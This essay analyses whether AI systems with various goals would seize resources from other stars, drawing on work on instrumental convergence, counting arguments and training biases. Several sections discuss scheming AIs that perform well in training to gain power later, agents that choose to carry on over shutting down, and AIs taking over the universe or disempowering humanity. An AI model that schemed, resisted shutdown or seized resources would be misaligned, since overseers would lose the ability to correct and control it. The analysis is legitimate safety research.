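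### Goals about one place

An AI that cares only about its home planet can still use materials from elsewhere to pursue its goal, so Bostrom expects even this AI to want outside matter for planning and defence. It might also want outside matter for energy, because the universe's expansion will put everything beyond the Local Group out of reach within about 100 billion years.

Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, worked out how a civilisation could bring stars home before that happens. It would surround each star with collectors and use the captured energy to push the star towards the centre of the civilisation. If all the energy went into motion, a star like the Sun would reach just over 1% of light speed after a billion years. The best candidates have between 20% and 100% of the Sun's mass, since heavier stars burn out on the way and lighter ones accelerate too slowly to overcome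 the expansion. If the stars could travel at up to 10% of light speed, the civilisation could gather them from as far as about 160 million light-years away. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise.

Nobody knows how to build such an engine, and *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) argues that the smaller stars don't produce enough power to cover these distances in time. It recommends moving to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity already holds a large supply of matter together. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) notes that sending matter home requires first travelling out to it, and that pulling matter out of a cluster against the cluster's gravity would waste a lot of energy. An AI guarding something portable could move to a cluster, but one that cared about a particular patch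 of space would have to stay there and spend energy bringing matter in.

Hooper's civilisation wants as much usable energy as possible, but many local goals need very little. A 10-watt lamp would use about 3 × 10²⁰ joules in a trillion years, which the Sun gives off in less than a millionth of a second. Even if the AI lost nearly all the energy it stored, it could keep the lamp lit from local supplies for longer than most stars will shine.

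Defence is therefore a better reason than fuel for an AI with a small local goal to expand further. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on If Anyone Builds It that an AI that wants to protect even one thing until the end of time has a reason to gather matter for defence against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. It might also want to deny those aliens the use of nearby stars. However, sending out self-copying machines is itself risky, because a faulty copy could attack what the AI is protecting. An AI that judged this more likely than an invasion would keep its defences close to home.

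### Deadlines

Some goals can't benefit from distant resources because the resources would arrive too late. If an AI has ten minutes to deliver a quart of milk, even light can't reach the Sun and return in time. Any deadline shorter than about eight years rules out fetching anything from another star, and a deadline of a few centuries still excludes nearly all of the Milky Way.

The deadline has to be a specific time. Gallow's AI wants to deliver its milk as soon as possible, and after delivering it, the AI may have a reason to keep checking that the delivery really happened, as Bostrom's AI does with its paperclips. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, checking after the ten minutes are up can't change whether the AI succeeded.

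But the AI might still be running after the deadline. Armstrong suggests that if it had failed at its task, it could take over the universe to investigate basic physics, hoping to discover time travel and go back to finish. Even if the chance of success were tiny, an AI with no other goals would have no reason not to try. If it regarded time travel as strictly impossible, it would be indifferent between all possible futures, including those in which it launches probes for no reason. Designers could deal with both cases by giving the AI a mild preference for switching itself off when time runs out, but a randomly selected AI would have that preference only by luck.

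An AI with repeated deadlines has to protect its ability to meet the later ones. Suppose it wants to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it turned Earth into machines for recounting this year's paperclips, people might fight back, which would threaten next year's production. After thousands of recounts, successful human resistance is much more likely than a counting error, so the AI should stop counting.

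This argument assumes that the recounting is the AI's only reason to want more resources. If the yearly target never ends, the AI must also plan for the Sun's death and will eventually need another star. It would then use distant resources without being expansionist, since it could manage with a few small stars, one after another. The smallest stars can shine for a trillion years or more.

### Discounting the future

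An AI with a positive discount rate values results less the later they come. The discount compounds, so a rate too low to affect a human's plans can make a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach almost worthless to the AI.

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe moving at half the speed of light would take about five million years to reach it. Suppose it contains 10¹¹ stars. At a yearly discount rate *r*, having them all in five million years is worth as much as having one star now when

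10¹¹ / (1 + r)^5,000,000 = 1

The break-even discount rate is about 0.0005% a year. At any higher rate, the AI would rather have one star today than Andromeda's stars later. If Andromeda had ten times as many stars, the break-even rate would rise only to about 0.00055%.

| Yearly discount rate | Value left after the trip to the nearest star | Distance at which 100 billion stars are worth one star now |
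|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 130 light-years |
| 1% | 92% | 1,300 light-years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 13,000 light-years |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 130,000 light-years |
| 0.0005% | almost 100% | 2.5 million light-years |

An AI doesn't have to give up a star to send a probe. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the solar collectors they describe would supply each galaxy's share of the launch energy in about 16 millionths of a second. But even if the launch required nothing else, an AI with a discount rate above roughly 0.0013% a year wouldn't use that energy to reach Andromeda. Needing so much less than a star makes little difference because the discount compounds over five million years.

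Bostrom raises a more serious objection, that discounting reduces future costs as well as future benefits. Today the AI hardly cares about a star that one of its probes could reach in a hundred million years, but it cares just as little about the matter that the probe will use up. Both will matter when the time comes, and the AI will launch the probe if the trip is worth making then. Neighbouring stars in the Milky Way are only a few light-years apart, and at a discount rate of 1% a star keeps most of its value over a trip that short. An AI could therefore fill the galaxy one short trip at a time, although it would never have spent resources on reaching the far side directly.

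Andromeda is different because there are few places to stop along the way. The wait will be about as long whenever the AI sets out, though somewhat shorter in the far future because the two galaxies are approaching each other. An impatient AI that declines the trip today will therefore probably keep declining it for a very long time.

Discounting also does little to protect anything close to Earth. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the 31 years needed to take Mercury apart would reduce the value of the resulting solar collectors to about 5% of what they would be worth if available immediately. But the Sun gives off roughly two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so an AI that could use that energy would still have a very strong reason to build the collectors, and to start soon.

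### A price too high for the gain

The usual argument for expansion assumes that extra resources can't leave an AI worse off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) limits this claim to cases where the AI can still carry out all its old plans as easily as before, and those plans are still worth as much. In practice, acquiring resources often breaks these conditions because it can take time, change the environment, and provoke other agents to respond.

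Opposition could be the largest deterrent for an early AI. A reader of Armstrong's post on satisficers suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because the attempt could lead to its defeat, and that it would do better to make very modest demands that humans, or a more powerful AI, would be likely to grant. This applies only while someone can resist.

An AI might also leave distant resources unused because they aren't the kind its goal requires. Another participant in the sandwich debate argued that an AI that makes gold ingots doesn't need all of its star's energy, because it will run out of gold first. A reply pointed out that nuclear reactions can turn other elements into gold, so more energy would mean more ingots. As the exchange illustrates, it is hard to find a material goal that plentiful energy wouldn't help with, but a goal such as proving one particular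 theorem might be held up by a missing idea.

A broader argument is that an AI would gain more by improving its computers than by expanding into space. In this view, an AI that wants more copies of itself, or more thinking, will choose whatever multiplies them fastest. Making its computers smaller and more efficient can double its capacity again and again using the same matter, while interstellar travel is slow and takes a lot of resources. Supporters of the argument note that people haven't colonised Antarctica, even though it is much easier to reach than Mars. They also point out that, for an AI that thought a million times faster than a human, exchanging messages with a colony ten light-years away would seem to take 20 million years.

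At first, improving its computers might seem more useful to an AI than collecting distant matter. If it could double its computing power every year without using more matter, it would have about 360 times as much by the time a probe traveling at half the speed of light reached the nearest star. Using that star's matter as well would only double the total.

Critics reply that physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. A rapidly improving AI might reach that limit soon, and could then grow only by acquiring more matter and energy. Defenders answer that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, has no known minimum energy use per step. But a reversible computer must keep a record of its inputs or undo its work, and eventually it runs out of blank memory. It then has to erase something, which takes energy, or build more memory, which takes matter.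 New physics might remove these limits, but it might just as easily make distant matter more useful, for example by showing how to compute with large black holes.

The argument also assumes that inward growth competes with expansion, which is true only if travel takes a lot of resources. If launching a probe takes a tiny fraction of a second of the Sun's output, the AI can do both. It could send each new computer design to the colony by radio, so a second star would double what the AI could do with the first. Inward growth is a good reason to delay expansion while probes require a lot of resources. It would rule out expansion permanently only if it continued without limit, and known physics gives little reason to expect that.

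Communication delay is a reason to leave distant resources unused that is harder to dismiss, because it remains even if probes take few resources to build and launch. An AI that wants to extend its own thinking gains little from a computer that takes years to reply. The delay isn't a problem for an AI that wants paperclips, or one that wants copies of itself whether or not it ever hears from them.

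### Goals with many parts

The AIs discussed so far each have one goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AIs to have many, and argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that this makes them less likely to be satisfied. A person's need for oxygen is satiable, since divers with enough air don't hoard more. The wish to improve the world is much harder to satisfy. Someone who has both is insatiable overall, because having enough oxygen doesn't weaken the wish to improve the world. Similarly, an AI with many limited preferences and one unlimited one would have a use for every star.

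If each of an AI's *n* preferences is satiable with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of them are satiable with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 preferences, that probability is 37% when *p* = 0.99 and about 0.003% when *p* = 0.9. So if the preferences are independent, an AI with many random preferences will almost certainly have at least one that is insatiable, unless *p* is very close to 1.

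But the parts may not be independent, because some limits apply to everything an agent wants. Suppose half of all AIs discount the future so steeply that no part of their goals gives them a use for other galaxies, while in the other half every part does. Then each part has a 50% chance of being limited, and so do all 100 together. If the parts were independent, the chance that all 100 were limited would be below one in 10³⁰.

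Counting parts can also support the opposite conclusion. If each of the 100 parts has a 1% chance of being a dislike of interfering with other stars, then 63% of AIs will have at least one such dislike. If the random draw favours no outcome in advance, a taste for using stars is no more likely than a distaste for it. Whether an AI uses other stars then depends on how strong its parts are.

Suppose an AI gains one unit of utility from every star it uses. If it also loses two units for every star it disturbs, it will leave them all alone. If it instead loses a million units only once, for breaking a rule against disturbing any star, it will obey the rule when it can reach only a thousand stars and break it when it can reach the whole Milky Way. Thorstad calls this kind of pattern "rapid swamping", in which an agent could achieve so much of one goal that the gain outweighs even human disempowerment.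 He thinks rapid swamping needs a separate argument, since a goal can be undesirable without being strong enough to outweigh the agent's other goals.

Risk can also make an AI's limited preferences outweigh an unlimited one. If 99.99% of an AI's possible utility comes from things it already has, and the remaining 0.01% from a preference for more stars that it can never fully satisfy, then it won't expand when expanding carries a 1% chance of losing what it has. The AI would act on the insatiable preference only if doing so put almost nothing else at risk, or if the value it placed on stars kept growing in proportion to their number.

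*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes arguments from instrumental convergence more generally, for assuming an agent with one overriding goal. It argues that agents with several values have to compromise, make trade-offs or choose partly by chance. That is a fair description of people, but a compromise doesn't necessarily leave much unused. If 99 of an AI's 100 goals don't depend on other galaxies and the last is best served by using all of them, the AI can use them all for that goal without sacrificing any of the others.

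In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument from adding up preferences a simplification of something harder to convey. Their underlying claim is that a mind can plan more simply and stably by trying to push the world in some direction than by pushing a little, not too hard, and never building anything that pushes harder. They offer this as a lesson from past research, without proof. If they are right, it affects which limits a randomly drawn mind would have, at least under a rule that favours simplicity.

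### Which limits would a random AI have?

Upper limits on utility are common, and in some models they are guaranteed. Tarsney assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, so every agent in his model has a best outcome and its utility has an upper limit. But this limit doesn't make the agents easy to satisfy, because the best outcome may require a galaxy's resources.

Rules that favour simple goals should produce more AIs that could be satisfied on Earth than rules that score every arrangement of matter separately. This is because the goal of having one switch on takes no longer to write down than the goal of having as many switches on as possible. Many of these AIs might still want a little more certainty that their goals have been met, and would expand if they could do so with almost no risk.

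The amount of resources needed to satisfy a satiable goal could vary enormously. Suppose that amount is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between one kilogram and 10⁵¹ kilograms, roughly the mass of the stars in all the galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. Then about half of satiable AIs would need no more than Earth's mass, and most of the others would need at least a large part of a star's mass.

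Local goals are rarer if they have to name their location. Picking out one star among the Milky Way's 250 billion takes about 38 bits, so under Arbital's rule a goal about the Sun in particular would be around 250 billion times less likely than a similar goal with no location. A goal about "wherever I am" could be much shorter, and a random AI might well have one. Similarly, a deadline of "one year from now" is shorter to specify than an arbitrary date. But with most local goals, an AI would still have a reason to build distant defences unless the goal also had a time limit, and a random draw is less likely to produce both limits than either one alone.

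How many randomly selected AIs would discount the future depends almost entirely on the rule for selecting them. If the weight an AI gave to next year relative to this year were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, only about five AIs in a million would be patient enough to prefer Andromeda's stars to a single star now. If the draw concerns only final outcomes, as in Tarsney's model and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, an agent discounts only if its goal happens to refer to time. Of these limits, steep discounting would be the most effective against expansion to other galaxies, but one of the least effective within the solar system.

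The difficulty of getting distant resources differs from the other four because it depends mostly on the AI's circumstances. If probes took too many resources to build or rivals were strong, almost every random AI that wanted distant resources would hold back. Most of them would go ahead once probes became easy to build or the rivals disappeared.

The combinations most likely to leave distant resources unused in those conditions probably need deliberate design. One would be a small task with a fixed deadline and a preference for stopping afterwards. Another would be a dislike of disturbing other stars that grows with the number of stars disturbed. Forethought's risk-averse AI would also need training, on choices between sure payments and gambles, and nobody could safely test beforehand whether it would stay risk-averse when it could gain the universe.

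## How does building an AI narrow the goals it might have?

Developers can't choose an AI's goals exactly, so its goals are still partly random. But developers' data, tests and budgets make some goals far more likely than others. If these factors make expansionist goals less likely, most of the first AIs built might leave other stars alone, even though most possible AIs would use them.

The effect is easy to calculate in odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of possible goals are expansionist, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that building favours the other goals by 100 to 1, meaning that a typical non-expansionist goal is 100 times as likely to come out of the process as a typical expansionist one. The new odds are

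(9 / 1) × (1 / 100) = 9 / 100

and the expansionist share falls to 9 in 109, or about 8%. If building is neutral between the two kinds of goal, the share stays at 90%.

| Expansionist share of possible goals | After a 100-to-1 bias against expansion | After no bias | After a 10-to-1 bias towards expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 8% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.999% |

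These numbers are invented, but the bottom row shows why the starting share matters. If nearly every possible goal is expansionist, as happens when each arrangement of matter gets its own random score, a bias of 100 to 1 barely changes that share.

Real biases can be much larger than that. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, yet engineers build cars that work. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ unwanted goals for every wanted one, 100 training updates that each halved the number of unwanted goals would bring the odds to even.

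A training update can change the relative odds of two kinds of AI only if they behave differently on the task. An AI that drafts contracts because it likes pleasing customers might write the same contract as one that hopes eventually to use every star in the galaxy. If so, scoring that contract doesn't change the odds, and neither does scoring a million others like it.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

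Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a theorem about goals that fit the same training equally well. They use the same kind of model as Turner and colleagues, in which a goal assigns a reward to every state. A goal is training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that goal. They assume that training picks one of these goals at random, with all of them equally likely.

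For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with its training. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

The theorem assumes that the agent reaches a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. From there, it can't return to any state it visited in training. Shutting down gives a reward once, but carrying on lets the agent return to some states over and over.

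Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10, the highest reward of any other state is 3, and the agent discounts later rewards so heavily that staying in one state forever is worth only two visits. The agent shuts down, because 10 is more than 2 × 3. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward of 3, the agent carries on, because 2 × 10 is more than 3. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so the new goal is training-compatible too.

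If *n* states would work in such a swap, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* different counterparts that favour carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore favour carrying on, which is 90% for nine states and 99% for ninety-nine. The more patient the agent is, the more states qualify. The proof also requires that no reward is negative, since an agent that expected only bad results might prefer to shut down.

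Applying the theorem to distant resources would mean replacing shutting down with staying on Earth. But an AI that stays on Earth still has many states it can revisit, so the answer would depend on how many distinct states there are on Earth and elsewhere. The theorems about fully random goals have the same difficulty.

The result depends on the assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. Under that assumption, the rewards in visited states provide no information about the rewards in unvisited ones, so training determines what the AI does in familiar situations, and in all others it acts like a randomly selected AI. No training task takes place at another star, so training would not change how the AI is likely to use distant resources, and a 90% share would stay at 90%.

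### Values an AI could easily have had

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions from permuted values, the ones an agent would have if we shuffled how much it values each outcome. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a person who would rob her, but he doubts he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more permutations would favour a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of an intelligent AI with reasonably good training, which would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

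A strong objection to Turner and colleagues is that they permute every reward, including those that training would have corrected. Krakovna and Kramar answer it best, by permuting only the rewards of states the AI didn't visit in training. If trainers have often rewarded an AI for helping old ladies, it keeps helping them in the situations it was trained on, under every permutation the method allows. All the permuted AIs would have done equally well in training, so their training results give no reason to expect one over another.

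Two sets of values that pass the same tests may not be equally easy to acquire. A man who learned to be kind on his own street could in principle approve of robbery in the next town without his neighbors noticing. Such people are rare, because what we learn in one place usually carries over to others. To answer Thorstad fully, someone would have to show that training often produces AIs whose values change as soon as they face a new situation.

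Some recent work suggests that an AI's values can change more easily than his example implies. In *emergent misalignment*, further training on narrowly harmful material makes a language model give stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this. But the change went in a recognisable direction, whereas a random permutation would have produced a jumble.

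Thorstad's objection also applies less strongly to taking apart empty star systems than to robbing old ladies. There is little doubt from human writing that robbing people is wrong, but people agree much less about whether it is wrong to take apart a lifeless planet. An AI could therefore learn human morality very well and still see no reason to leave the planet alone.

### Does counting goals tell us anything?

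Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw is a precise version of a counting argument, which predicts that an AI will have some property because most of the goals it might have would give it that property. The best-known dispute about such arguments concerns scheming. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training at least partly to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer must care about what happens after the training episode, the period over which the results of its actions affect how training adjusts it. Using another star would take years at least, so almost any goal that another star could help achieve involves events after the episode.

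Carlsmith distinguishes a strict counting argument from a hazy one. The strict argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-range goal and still do well in training, while other AIs need fairly specific goals, so training will probably produce a schemer. He gives more weight to the hazy argument, which concludes only that scheming is a serious possibility unless there is some reason training would not produce it.

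Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. They describe an experiment that trained a network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. The number of functions that give the right answers to all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions are wrong about most of the other problems. Yet trained networks learn to add. Networks that fit their training data but fail on new examples aren't hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some that fitted the data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new examples. These were close to the network that ordinary training produced, which got 98.5% of the new examples right.

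Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we know of no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Suppose we draw a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we pick the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole circle. The probability that a randomly chosen AI has a particular goal likewise depends on how we choose goals at random.

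Several people replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the network settings that training chooses among. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, and it can still predict that they will have bad goals. One commenter on the essay argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument, since a program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

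Another commenter doubted that counting the possible goals still mattered once they were weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is close to 60%. The same commenter noted that in the CoinRun research, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin.

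Belrose and Pope's argument counts against a uniform draw over functions, and so against the assumption behind Krakovna and Kramar's 90%. It doesn't show that training favours goals that leave distant resources unused. Researchers could test the addition network on new problems, and the intended function was also simple. But with distant resources, limited and unlimited goals may fit the training equally well, so the outcome depends on which kind training produces more easily.

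### Which functions does training favour?

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured how far they could move a trained network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in various directions before its behaviour changed by more than a small amount. They used these distances to estimate the size of the region of settings that behave in nearly the same way. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance of landing in that region at random was about one in 10^360,000,000. Networks that had overfitted, doing well on their training data but badly on new data, had smaller regions than networks that generalised well.

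These findings fit the volume hypothesis, the idea that simple functions fill more of the space of possible settings and that training tends to end up in the larger regions. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strictest version, in which the chance of each result is exactly proportional to the size of its region. They also suggest that Adam, a popular training method, may partly cancel the advantage of simple functions.

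The hypothesis also has some theoretical support. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks of a basic type, functions that much narrower networks could compute take up disproportionately large regions of parameter space. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that such explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models, and that nobody has proved this kind of simplicity leads to good generalisation.

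If the volume hypothesis is roughly right, the goal of a first-built AI is like a random draw from the goals that do well in training, with simpler goals favoured, as under Arbital's rule. It is much less like a random draw from goals that give every arrangement of matter its own score. Whether such an AI would be expansionist then depends partly on whether adding a limit to a goal makes it less simple.

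### Are unlimited goals simpler?

When Bostrom called a pi-calculating AI easier to build than one with human-like values, he was comparing simple goals with complicated ones. A simple goal can still be limited. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues more directly that unlimited goals are simpler. An AI's goals rate the states of its internal model of the world, and he thinks rating the whole model takes less machinery than restricting the rating to a certain region, period and amount of effort. If training leaves an AI with a hundred separate goals, he expects at least one to be unlimited, which would be enough to make the AI want to surround the Sun with solar collectors.

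He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that tries to hold on to every pawn. Programmers could write a version that gives pawns away once it is sure of winning, but that version wouldn't be any simpler. Carlsmith makes a similar point about time. If developers train an AI to solve the maths problems they give it, and allow five minutes for each, the AI might still care about a problem after the five minutes are up, because "solve this problem" has no time limit.

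Carlsmith doubts that simplicity does much to favor unlimited goals. Any highly capable AI already needs to represent complicated concepts to understand the world, so giving it a goal may only require a pointer to one of them. If the AI has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, that label would take up one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters. "On Earth" and "until this task is finished" are concepts too, so adding a limit would take very few extra parameters.

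But a limit on a goal can take up almost no room in the network and still make the goal much less likely. Under Arbital's rule, each extra bit halves a goal's probability, however large the network is. The strict volume hypothesis has a similar consequence if each extra bit fixes one more part of the network. A limit that took seven extra bits would make a goal 128 times less likely, enough to cancel a 100-to-1 bias in favour of limited goals. Carlsmith's calculation is the relevant one if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for earning more reward. If it matters because simple functions fill more of parameter space, Yudkowsky's argument could be decisive even though the saving is tiny.

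An AI's likely goals also depend on which concepts have short labels. An efficient system would give its shortest labels to the concepts it uses most. An AI that works through millions of separate tasks would constantly use "this task" but might hardly ever need "all the matter within reach". Carlsmith finds it implausible that training an AI to collect gold coins would make it want to maximise hydrogen just because hydrogen is easy to represent, though he notes that this might happen if simplicity alone decided its goals. If the things that matter in training are simple for the AI to represent, the rewarded task has the advantage of simplicity too.

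One experiment suggests that limits can be hard to teach. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes an attempt to train models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally otherwise. The researchers succeeded by penalizing changes in the models' behavior on other subjects. The related conference paper reports that general misalignment was a more stable and efficient solution than the narrow kind. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although the experiment tested a limit on subject matter rather than on space or time. The same tendency could also help a reluctance to take too much generalize.

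### Human text, short tasks and local aims

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict human writing, so it learns a great deal about what people want. Thorstad argues that a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make crude mistakes about goals. In one experiment, for example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. An AI that already understands a human goal needs less further training to adopt it, though it can understand the goal without having it.

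An AI that took on human goals might still want to use other galaxies. Most people have no plans for them, but Yudkowsky argues that we can't conclude much from this, because nobody has ever offered them a galaxy. He thinks some people really would do nothing with the universe if they could have it, but fewer than seem unambitious now. Nearly everything people have written comes from a time when they couldn't reach even the nearest star, and some of it is by people who were eager to go. Human text therefore probably biases an AI towards a mixture of goals, including some expansionist ones.

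Short tasks select against long-range goals more directly. If an AI planned how to reach Andromeda while it was supposed to be writing a contract, it would probably write a worse contract, and training would change the AI. Carlsmith expects this pressure to work best before the AI understands that it is in training. Once it understands, an AI that wants resources from other stars has a reason to write excellent contracts until it is free to do something else. Its contracts are then no evidence of its goals, and scoring them could stop selecting against long-range goals.

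Carlsmith thinks some bias against scheming would remain, because scheming takes extra reasoning. As a rough illustration, he supposes that a network can carry out 10,000 steps in a row and that deciding to behave well for ulterior reasons takes ten of them, or about 0.1% of its computation. He estimates that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth of its parameters, so training would seem to favour the AI that doesn't scheme. He also describes an objection from Katja Grace. If any long-range goal leads to the same good behaviour, nothing in training holds a particular goal in place. The goal might drift, so behaving well would be a poor way for an AI to protect it.

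Developers may also be wrong about how short their tasks are. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent could take a reward of 1 each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. One common training method taught agents to take the 1. Another method was supposed to ignore rewards from later days, but in some runs it produced agents that gave up the 1 almost 90% of the time. According to Carlsmith, agents that cooperated were more likely to be in a day that followed cooperation, so the method credited cooperation with the reward passed on from the day before.

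Developers might also deliberately limit an AI's goals. In the comments on Armstrong's post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, one reader argued that people trying to build a safe AI would probably give their early prototypes goals that concerned only their own planet, to limit the damage from mistakes and make the AI easier to reason about. The reader expected weapon makers to do the same for efficiency. Another reader gave the familiar reply that an AI with a goal about one place can still have endless use for outside resources.

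With present methods, developers can limit an AI's training tasks to Earth without necessarily limiting its goals to Earth. An AI trained only on terrestrial contracts might acquire the goal of getting good contracts for its customers, or of getting as many good contracts as possible anywhere. Its training record would look the same in both cases. To favor the narrower goal, developers would need tasks in which the AI could gain something by going beyond its assignment, and would have to reward it for not doing so.

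### An AI with no single goal

Belrose and Pope doubt that trained AIs will have the kind of goals we have assumed so far, ones we could in principle list and count. They think an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, we may not learn much from the share of possible goals that are expansionist, because training never selects a goal at all.

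Even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in every possible way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the model proposed far more plans, the planner might pick a strange one, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They see no reason for it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The second program learned from ordinary medical plans, so nothing would make it give blackmail an extreme score. A similar system for drafting contracts could search through billions of drafts without evaluating one that involves a trip to an asteroid.

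This makes expansion less likely for systems that choose among familiar kinds of plan. It is less reassuring about an AI that can invent new kinds of plan and check whether they would work. Yudkowsky argues that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them more persistent, and companies will want to sell AIs that can solve hard problems. Such an AI could expand without having a single goal that explained all its behaviour, as long as it recognised that outside resources would help with something it was trying to do and could get them.

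Carlsmith also expects that an AI's motives may be mixed and hard to separate from its skills. All of these motives have to lead to roughly the behaviour that earns reward in training. An AI that likes both gold coins and gold in general will do well in training as long as coins are the only gold around. If trainers introduce gold cupcakes and the AI wastes time on them, its general liking for gold will probably weaken. But trainers can't give an AI a distant galaxy to use, so a motive that affects only what it would do with one could survive training.

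### Weighing the chance of no bias

Nobody knows how strong the bias is, so an estimate has to average over several possibilities. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that was somewhat more capable than a human, understood its situation, and had been trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

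Suppose again that 90% of possible goals are expansionist. As a rough illustration, suppose that training is neutral between goals if the AI is a schemer and otherwise favours non-expansionist ones by 100 to 1. With a 25% chance of scheming, the probability that the AI is expansionist is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 8% ≈ 29%

With a 0.1% chance, it is about 8%. In the first case, more than three-quarters of the risk comes from AIs whose goals were unaffected by training. Making the bias ten times stronger among the other AIs would reduce the total only to about 23%. The true figure for schemers could also be above 90%, because a schemer's goals must already extend beyond its training, as must almost any goal that another star's resources could advance.

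## Would an AI with modest aims stay modest?

Suppose the first AI built has only satiable or local goals, such as keeping a lamp lit or its score high, and leaves other stars alone. Those stars might still be used, because its developers could replace it with a more ambitious AI, it could change itself or build a less modest successor, or someone else's AI could expand instead.

### A more profitable replacement

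In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call this a failure and build another AI. If it stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. He expects the later AIs to be more tenacious, because an easygoing AI can't solve hard problems and solving them always brings a little more profit. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point about science. Plenty of people give up at the first setback, but tenacious individuals and institutions drive humanity's large achievements. A mind that could match those achievements would probably need some tenacity too.

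The AI in the woods is a poor example of a modest AI, though. OpenAI would replace it because it does no work. An AI that drafts excellent contracts all day and wants only a good score for each one also has modest aims, and customers would pay for it. Commercial pressure works against modest aims only if those aims make an AI worse at its job.

An AI might continue to want very little for itself while taking large risks for its owner. In the comments on Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, one critic objected that an AI helping to run a company with trillions of dollars can't be very averse to risk. Forethought replies that employers already handle this problem. Most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, so funds design bonuses that make them bolder with the fund's. Forethought also argues that an AI that gets little utility from an extra dollar needn't work less hard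 for it, since utilities describe which gambles an agent prefers, not how much effort it makes. If Forethought is right, whether such an AI went after distant resources such as asteroids would depend on its owner's ambitions.

Developers might also replace a modest AI because they disliked what they learned about it. Forethought wants companies to pay AIs to reveal any goals that their developers didn't intend. Another commenter on the proposal doubted that companies would deploy an AI that had admitted to such goals. Companies might instead keep retraining until they got an AI that turned the payments down. That could select for AIs whose goals small payments can't satisfy.

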